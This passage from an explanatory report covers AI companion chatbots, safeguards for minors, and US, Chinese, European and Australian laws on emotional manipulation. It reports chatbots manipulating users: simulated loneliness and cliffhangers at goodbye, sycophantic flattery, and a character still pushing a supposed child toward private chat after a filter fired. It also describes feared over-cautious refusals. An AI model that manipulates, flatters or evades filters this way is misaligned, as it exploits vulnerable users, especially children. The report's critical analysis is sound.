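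The same problem affects filters for sexual content. Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, describes an exchange from Character.AI's bankruptcy case in which a researcher posed as a 12-year-old. After the filter removed one of its messages, a character that claimed to be 21 still tried to move the supposed child to a private chat. One exchange can't show how common this is, but it shows why testers should keep going after a filter has worked once.

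OpenAI can also alert a parent whose account is linked to their teenager's. Software looks for signs of serious danger, and OpenAI sends alerts in a limited set of high-risk cases. In August 2026 it said it was adding alerts about eating disorders. It limits what it shares with the parent, which protects the privacy of the teenager's other conversations.

Parental alerts depend on several steps, and each step fails for some families. Suppose half of the parents of teenagers in danger have linked accounts, the software detects 80% of dangerous conversations, and 90% of parents who get an alert read it in time. Then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, of these teenagers have a parent who finds out. Raising the detection rate to 95% would increase this only to about 43%, and getting more families to link their accounts could achieve more.

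Brinsa also mentions a test in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are far too few to give a failure rate, and Brinsa's description of the test is second-hand. Still, the absence of a warning does not prove that a child's conversations are safe. A larger test would also need to include harmless conversations, since parents who get several false alarms may start ignoring warnings.

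Character.AI's Parental Insights feature, introduced in March 2025, gives parents less information but requires less of the software. Under-18s can send a parent a weekly report on their activity that leaves out their conversations, according to THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). A mother might learn that her daughter spends three hours a day with one character, which is a good reason to ask about it. But the daughter decides whether to share the report, and children with the most to hide are probably the least likely to share it.

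### When the company ends the relationship

A safeguard can cause distress if it takes away something a user relies on. Character.AI gave teenagers about four weeks' notice and reduced their chat time before ending open-ended chat. This was gentler than Replika's overnight change in 2023, but it is unknown whether it caused less distress. Some teenagers may have used the time to say goodbye and find something else to do, while others may have spent it dreading the end.

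Companies also close for reasons unrelated to safety. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which users of the companion app Soulmate described its shutdown as the loss of a relationship. Some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Character.AI's adult users faced the prospect of a similar loss in October 2026, when *An Update on Character.ai* warned that the platform would close if no suitable buyer came forward.

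The proposed sale then created a conflict between continuity and privacy. In *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, Hong (2026) reported a $10 million offer that put no privacy limits on the buyer. The terms in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* exclude accounts belonging to under-18s. This protects children only if the company has their ages right. A 15-year-old who signed up as 20 could have her chats transferred with the adults', while one who gave her real age may lose stories she spent a year writing.

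Namvarpour and colleagues propose giving users control over the companion's memory, data they can take elsewhere, and both technical and emotional support for leaving.

User-controlled memory would let a person see what the app has stored about her, correct it and delete parts of it. After ending a romantic role-play, she might remove the pet names and the anniversary but keep the notes on her job search. Deletion would have to cover summaries as well as the original chats, or the character could still bring up the anniversary. Such control could reduce unwanted reminders, but it could also let someone shape a companion that never mentions anything uncomfortable.

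Portable data would let users download their chats and the character's description in a form that other apps could read. A user could then leave a company that raised its prices or changed the character, which might give the company less power over her. The copied character may disappoint her, because a different model will not write in quite the same way, as the ChatGPT user who tried to move her partner to GPT-5 found. Portability could also make it easier to carry a harmful relationship into an app with fewer safeguards. A file containing two years of confessions is dangerous on a computer shared with an abusive husband, so exports need protection and users need a way to erase them.

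An app could start helping users leave by giving them advance notice, a date, and a chance to save or delete old conversations. Once a user asks to leave, it could stop sending messages in the character's voice. It might offer very attached users shorter sessions over a few weeks and suggest that they tell a friend, while keeping immediate deletion available to anyone. Chen and Hiniker point to a precedent in dating apps, where an order required Match Group to simplify cancellation after complaints about misleading notifications.

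Namvarpour and colleagues base their proposals on users' accounts, and nobody appears to have compared these endings in a trial. For some people, gradual withdrawal may be worse than a sudden stop because it reminds them every day that the relationship is ending.

### Rewriting a goodbye

The end of an ordinary session is easier to improve. Suppose a user tells her companion she is going to bed because she has an early shift. A manipulative reply might be, "Already? I get so lonely when you're gone. And there's something about us I've been meaning to tell you..."

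| Part of the reply | What it does | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Already?" | Suggests that she is leaving too soon | Cut it |
| "I get so lonely when you're gone." | Makes her responsible for the character's supposed feelings | Replace it with a kind wish for her |
| "There's something about us I've been meaning to tell you..." | Makes her curious enough to stay | Cut it |

A better reply would be: "Sleep well, and good luck with the early shift. I hope you and your sister have a lovely Saturday." It is friendly and draws on what she said earlier. It contains no question, so she doesn't have to answer, and it mentions someone in her life without a lecture about seeing more people.

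Adding "Tell me all about it on Sunday!" would be a harder case. A friend might well write that, and many users would like it. But it also makes her slightly obliged to return, and a company that rewards return visits would have reason to put such a line in every goodbye. She loses little if the line is left out, since she can tell the companion about Saturday if she wants to.

The company would then have to check that the app follows this pattern beyond one carefully written example. It could repeat the farewell audit by De Freitas and colleagues with new wording, long-standing accounts and users who say they are leaving for good. Flourish gave no manipulative replies in the original audit, which suggests that a low rate of them is achievable, at least after short chats. The test should also cover the next hour, because a graceful goodbye does little good if the app sends a notification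 ten minutes later asking where she went.

If a user has been writing about wanting to die and then types "goodbye, thank you for everything", wishing him a good night could be disastrous. The chatbot should ask directly whether he is thinking of killing himself and help him reach someone who can be with him. A company that trains its model never to delay users who want to leave therefore has to test these conversations separately.

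## Laws and proposed rules

A company can train its chatbot to let users leave, then reverse the change a month later. A law can prevent this only if it covers how chatbots treat users' feelings, and most early laws did not. In 2025, New York became the first state to regulate companion chatbots. According to Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails*, the state's law required referrals to crisis services and recurring reminders that the user was not talking to a human. Most rules about romance, flattery and pressure to return came a year later.

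In the summer of 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank, was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (Gluck and Fryc, 2026). Its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* also lists 16 laws that 15 states had already enacted, some of which cover chatbots in general or mental health chatbots rather than companion chatbots specifically.

### Which chatbots the laws cover

Most British adults who use AI for company use a general-purpose assistant. If people elsewhere do the same, a law that covered only products sold as companions would miss most of this use.

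California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, however its maker markets it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a companion chatbot is an AI system that responds in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. The law exempts three kinds of product:

- bots used only for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical help
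- video game characters that can't discuss anything outside the game
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses

A bank's chatbot that answers questions about accounts is exempt, but ChatGPT probably isn't, because people don't use it only for work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 1119* (2026), concludes that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini can be companion chatbots. TechNet, a technology industry group, also reads the definition as covering general-purpose systems and objects to it partly for that reason. Neither interpretation is binding, but the agreement between them gives this reading some support.

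AB 1064, a bill that California's governor vetoed in 2025, had a narrower definition, covering only chatbots that remembered the user, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a dialogue about personal matters. A company might have avoided the law by removing the unprompted questions, though that would have changed how the chatbot built a bond with the user.

### SB 243

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Newsom signs bill to protect minors from ‘unregulated’ AI chatbots*. (Some summaries give July 2027, which is when companies must start sending annual reports to the state.)

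The law requires companies to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it is human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm that includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind her every three hours that she is talking to an AI and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling her to engage in sexual conduct.

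Most users will not see the three-hour reminder. The average Character.AI user spent about two hours a day on the service in 2026, so even someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would close the app before the first reminder. A company also avoids the duties towards minors if it never learns a user's age.

SB 243 deals with deception, suicide and sexual material, and only its break reminder concerns how much a minor uses a chatbot. The law does not prohibit a chatbot from telling a 14-year-old that it loves her and will be lonely when she leaves.

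### The veto of AB 1064

AB 1064 would have gone further by barring companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviour, according to the legislative analysis published with the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). That behaviour included encouraging self-harm, offering unsupervised therapy, engaging in sexual conversation, being excessively sycophantic and putting engagement ahead of the bill's other safeguards.

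Newsom called such interactions "abhorrent" but vetoed the bill in October 2025. He wrote that its restrictions were so broad they might amount to a total ban for minors, who need to learn to use AI safely. He promised to work on another bill in 2026.

The word "capable" made his worry about a ban reasonable. Suppose a chatbot encourages disordered eating in one of every million conversations with teenagers. Over ten million such conversations, the company can foresee about ten failures, however hard it has tried to prevent them. Read literally, the bill might have barred minors from using any chatbot based on a language model.

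An industry coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) also argued that companies couldn't judge what counted as sycophancy. It pointed out that a chatbot should sometimes take account of a user's beliefs, as when a seven-year-old asks ChatGPT about Santa.

Critics of the veto could reply that legislators had already narrowed the bill to the worst behaviour. The American privacy group EPIC, in its *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, describes the bill's restrictions as more substantial than those in SB 243.

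### Adam's Law

Newsom signed the successor, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It was one of 13 bills on children's online safety that he signed that day, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. Another, AB 1709, restricts features such as infinite scroll on social media for under-16s. SB 1119 is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. It passed the Senate by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

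The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" to prevent bad replies, so a rare failure doesn't automatically break the law. This table compares it with SB 243:

| | SB 243 | SB 1119 (users under 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 July 2027 for most duties |
| Disclosure | To anyone who might be misled, and to known minors | Repeated notices during long chats |
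| Crisis protocol | Refer suicidal users to a crisis service | Also alert a linked parent or offer a direct connection to a helpline |
| Sexual content | Limits on explicit images and on urging known minors to have sex | No obscene or sexual abuse material |
| Simulated romance | No rule | No romantic interest in the child |
| Engagement | No rule beyond break reminders | No push notifications by default; no discouraging breaks |
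| Session length | A reminder every three hours | One hour per session and two hours per day by default |
| Age assurance | None | An age signal, or child protections for everyone |
| Minors' access | A warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | Allowed, but parents can block under-16s |
| Audits | None | The first by 2029 for existing products, then every two years |
| Private lawsuits | Anyone injured, for at least $1,000 per violation | Children who suffer actual harm |

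Several of the new rules deal directly with attachment. A company has to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from claiming to have emotions, claiming a special understanding of a child, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The chatbot also shouldn't ask for gifts to keep the relationship going or suggest that the child needs to return often.

These rules would cover some manipulative goodbyes more clearly than others. A chatbot that says "I get so lonely when you're gone" is claiming an emotion, so the company would have to try to prevent it. The rules are less clear about "Before you go, I want to say one more thing," which claims no emotion. A prosecutor could argue that it discourages breaks, but the company could reply that the chatbot was only finishing a conversation. Hints like this kept people chatting longest in the farewell experiments, so the rules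 may be least clear about the most effective tactic.

The time limits apply to each company separately, so a child who reaches two hours on one app can open a competitor's and start again. The limits should still help children who lose sleep talking to a single character, but they leave plenty of time to become attached to that character.

The law also requires the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off by default, with some exceptions for users aged 16 and over. This protects privacy, but it may do little to prevent attachment, judging by the British trial.

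Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings, so a child cannot switch them off. But because the definition probably includes ChatGPT, the two-hour limit would cover homework as well as companionship. A 17-year-old whose parents never link an account could be cut off while revising for an exam.

### Dates, audits and damages

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, apparently to avoid having two sets of rules. The deletion has no start date of its own, so under California's usual rule it would take effect on 1 January 2027. The replacement duties begin on 1 July 2027. As written, the two laws may therefore leave companies with no duty to give minors break reminders for the first six months of 2027, though companies would still need a suicide protocol.

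The audits come later still, and companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt until 2032. That would exempt Chai and Character.AI, whose reported revenues are far lower. The exemption spares small firms a large expense, but outside auditors will examine OpenAI years before they examine some companies whose main product is a relationship with a chatbot.

Families can sue only if a child has suffered actual harm, and emotional harm has to amount to serious emotional distress. A girl who has drifted away from her friends while talking to a companion every evening might not qualify. Public prosecutors don't have to prove that kind of distress. They can seek penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost up to $50 million.

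### What lobbying changed

Early versions of SB 243 required independent audits, but legislators removed that requirement after what TechNet called "industry engagement". In early 2026 Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, and OpenAI proposed a ballot measure to regulate chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected to the proposal and to OpenAI's part in writing it. One of them, Children Now, said the proposal contained numerous loopholes. The sponsors halted the campaign, and SB 1119 included parts of their framework.

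According to the committee's analysis, the 25 June version of the bill required annual audits, allowed punitive damages and gave researchers access to anonymised audit data. Industry groups opposed the audits and the damages. After changes over the summer, the final law requires audits every two years and omits punitive damages and the researchers' access.

Its rules on attachment became stronger over the same period. The June version did not mention romantic interest, claims of special understanding or encouraging emotional reliance. Some child-safety groups had asked for rules closer to New York's, and the committee's staff suggested considering them. Legislators also replaced a ban on notifications at certain hours with a default setting that turns them off at all hours.

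A change to the rule on sycophantic replies could also weaken the law, though less obviously. The June version banned "excessively sycophantic" replies, defined as those that validated users to increase engagement and that impaired their judgement. Companies said this was too subjective. The final law instead covers excessive praise or flattery out of proportion to the context. This is easier to test, because nobody has to establish why the chatbot gave the reply, but it covers less. For example, a chatbot that tells a child "Your parents had no right to do that" takes the child's side after hearing only the child's account, but the reply contains no praise.

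OpenAI supported the final law, and Lecher quotes its view that the law preserves "continued access to useful AI tools". OpenAI can more easily afford to comply than a start-up can, and it had reason to prefer this law to one like AB 1064, though its support doesn't show that the law is weak.

Some groups wanted stricter rules than the final law contains. The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for a ban on unpredictable rewards designed to increase children's use, which the law doesn't mention. CFT, a teachers' union, wanted a clear ban on simulating affection or friendship, but the law mentions only romance.

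### New York's ban on unsafe features

New York went further in regulating friendship with chatbots. Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 9051 on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The law allows minors to use companion chatbots but bans a dozen features for users under 18.

According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, New York's law prohibits a chatbot from suggesting that it is human, stating or implying that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, making emotional appeals, or flattering the user. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) summarises part of the law as a ban on "building emotional dependency". The bill's text, published by the New York State Senate, also covers replies that encourage secrecy or self-isolation.

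Under California's law, a character could probably tell a 13-year-old, "I'm glad we're friends", since that is neither romantic nor a claim of special understanding. In New York, the same statement would count as implying a personal relationship. New York's approach addresses companionship more directly, but it could also cover harmless products. For example, a Spanish-teaching chatbot that calls itself the pupil's tutor might be implying a professional relationship.

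The Business Council of New York State argued that a state bill restricting minors' use of AI chatbots would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The bill would come closer to such a ban for Replika, which sells companionship, than for ChatGPT.

In its *Veto Request on NY S 9051 A 10379* (2026), CCIA asked Hochul to veto the bill. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, urged her to sign it unchanged. The group said that more than 300 mental health practitioners in the state supported the bill and stressed that the industry had not written it.

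The law's protections apply when a company has "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. That standard alone would give companies a reason not to ask users' ages, but LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that they must also check ages and offer more than one method, including one that doesn't need government identification. They must then delete the age data. The attorney general will write the detailed rules, so the law's strength depends partly on how accurate those rules require the checks to be.

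The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $25,000, and Levy reports that a company could also have to shut down a chatbot or destroy data.

### Washington State and Congress

Washington's HB 2225, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027, comes closest to addressing the tactics tested in the farewell experiments. It bars companies from using manipulative techniques to prolong a minor's emotional relationship with a chatbot, including simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when the user tries to end a conversation or delete an account. According to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, chatbots must also tell users that they are not human, every hour for minors and every three hours for everyone else.

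No comparable federal law exists. By the summer of 2026 the House had passed the KIDS Act (HR 7757), which would require a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human and, according to the tracker, contains only one other kind of chatbot provision. Senate committees had approved Republican Ted Cruz's CHATBOT Act (S 4407) and Democrat Ed Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act (S 4199). In late October Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI, while President Trump warned states against regulating it.

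The strictest federal proposal is the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify every user's age. It is not among the three federal bills in the tracker.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, opened an inquiry in September 2025 by ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test chatbots' effects on children and how they make money from engagement. Such orders gather information and don't accuse a company of breaking the law. The answers could be valuable because the companies have A/B test results and data on how often users return, which outside researchers lack.

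States can also use their existing consumer protection laws. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. The accusation about adults is notable because nearly all of the new American rules on attachment protect only minors.

### Regulating the reply or the reason for it

The laws in California, New York and Washington mostly govern what a chatbot writes. They don't stop a company from training a reward model to predict whether a user will keep writing. A company could stop its chatbot from ever claiming to be lonely and still train it to favour whichever permitted replies bring teenagers back.

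New York's law has a clause about optimising engagement, but it applies only to replies that override the chatbot's safety guardrails. If a company's chatbot stays within those guardrails, the company can apparently still optimise for engagement. California's required risk assessment might reveal such training, because companies have to evaluate severe psychological harm. But companies do the assessment themselves and don't have to publish the results in full.

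In a December 2025 letter to AI companies, the attorneys general of 42 states addressed the incentive more directly. They asked companies to separate decisions about revenue from decisions about model safety, and to judge staff on safety as well as growth. Under the first request, the people responsible for increasing the number of daily users would not have decided whether to release the flattering GPT-4o update. However, the companies had no duty to follow the letter.

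### China, Europe and Australia

China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. The draft would forbid companies from designing these services to replace social interaction or induce dependence. It also calls for companies to assess how dependent users are, step in when someone shows signs of addiction, remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave. Minors would need a guardian's consent to use the services for emotional companionship.

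Unlike the American laws, the draft applies its rules on dependence to adults too. But assessing dependence means analysing intimate conversations, and the draft also restricts political content, so an adult who confides in a companion might reasonably fear the monitoring more than becoming dependent. It would also be hard to prove that a company meant to replace human contact, because it could say it wanted to relieve loneliness.

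The European Union's AI Act has no special category for companions. It bans AI that uses manipulative techniques, or exploits weaknesses due to age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A companion that pleads with users might meet that description, but a regulator would have to show the harm, and researchers mostly lack evidence of lasting harm. The Act also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI.

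Privacy law has had more effect on AI companions in Europe so far. In 2023, an order from Italy's data protection authority led Replika to remove erotic role-play. The reaction showed that a regulator can cause grief by enforcing a sensible rule without considering how the company will carry it out. In 2025, the authority fined Replika's owner €5 million, partly over the app's age checks.

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with each other. It covers a site where people publish characters for others to use, but a private chatbot may fall outside it. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap by applying the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. That would help with sexual abuse material, but not with legal content such as a chatbot telling a lonely man it can't live without him.

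Australia's codes, in force since March 2026, require companion services to keep sexual and self-harm material away from children, using age checks where necessary. Like the British plan, they mostly regulate content, so a companion could comply with them and still routinely ask children not to end a conversation.

### Speech, privacy and access

Companies may challenge the American laws on free-speech grounds under the First Amendment. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that California's proposed ban on sycophancy was vague enough to invite censorship. Rules on flattery and opinions are more vulnerable to this argument than rules requiring crisis referrals, because flattery is ordinarily legal.

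The Assembly committee's staff disagree. They cite legal scholars who argue that an AI has no speech rights of its own, so a restriction matters only if it limits what a person expresses or is entitled to hear. In a 2024 Supreme Court case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection might weaken as an AI makes more of the choices. The staff conclude that states can regulate chatbots' replies until a court with authority to settle the question rules otherwise.

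If constitutional protection depends on human authorship, it might, oddly, be stronger for Ani's deliberate possessiveness than for GPT-4o's flattery. Someone at xAI wrote the instructions for Ani's jealousy, while GPT-4o's flattery emerged from training. A court could still decide that the Constitution does not protect jealousy used to sell a product.

Age checks burden adults too, because everyone has to go through them to identify the minors. Ambrose's report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation opposes such checks. California's system avoids part of this problem. From 2027, a parent who sets up a child's phone or computer can enter the child's age, and the device will send apps only an age range, so nobody has to upload a passport to a companion app. But a child who borrows her mother's laptop may appear to be an adult.

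California also allows a company to skip the age check if it gives every user the protections required for children. Companies that sell romantic chatbots to adults are unlikely to choose this. Companies that make homework assistants might, because their products have little need to claim to be in love.

Restrictions can also harm young people who have nobody safe to talk to. California's law allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying. But a company worried about penalties might make its chatbot respond to any sad message with a helpline number and end the conversation. The rule against encouraging children to rely on a chatbot for emotional support makes this more likely, even though comforting a child once is different from encouraging reliance.

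### Compliance and effects

TechNet objected to SB 1119 in the summer of 2026, pointing out that there was "no empirical record" of whether SB 243 was working. The criticism was fair, but waiting for a record would have left SB 243's weaker rules in place for longer.

The first official figures will come from reports that companies must make from July 2027, which will include the number of times each company referred users to a crisis service. If that number doubles, the company may have become better at detecting danger, its users may be in more distress, or its software may be raising more false alarms. The reports won't include how many users then contacted the service, and they won't measure attachment.

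Because the new laws start on different dates, researchers could test their effect by repeating the farewell audit on accounts registered to 15-year-olds in New York, California and a state without such a law, once before January 2027 and again in the spring and autumn. If manipulative goodbyes became less common first in New York and then in California after July, the laws would be the likely cause. If companies changed their chatbots everywhere at once, researchers would see the improvement but couldn't separate the laws' effect from that of lawsuits or bad publicity. To find out whether children became less dependent, they would also have to follow the children themselves.
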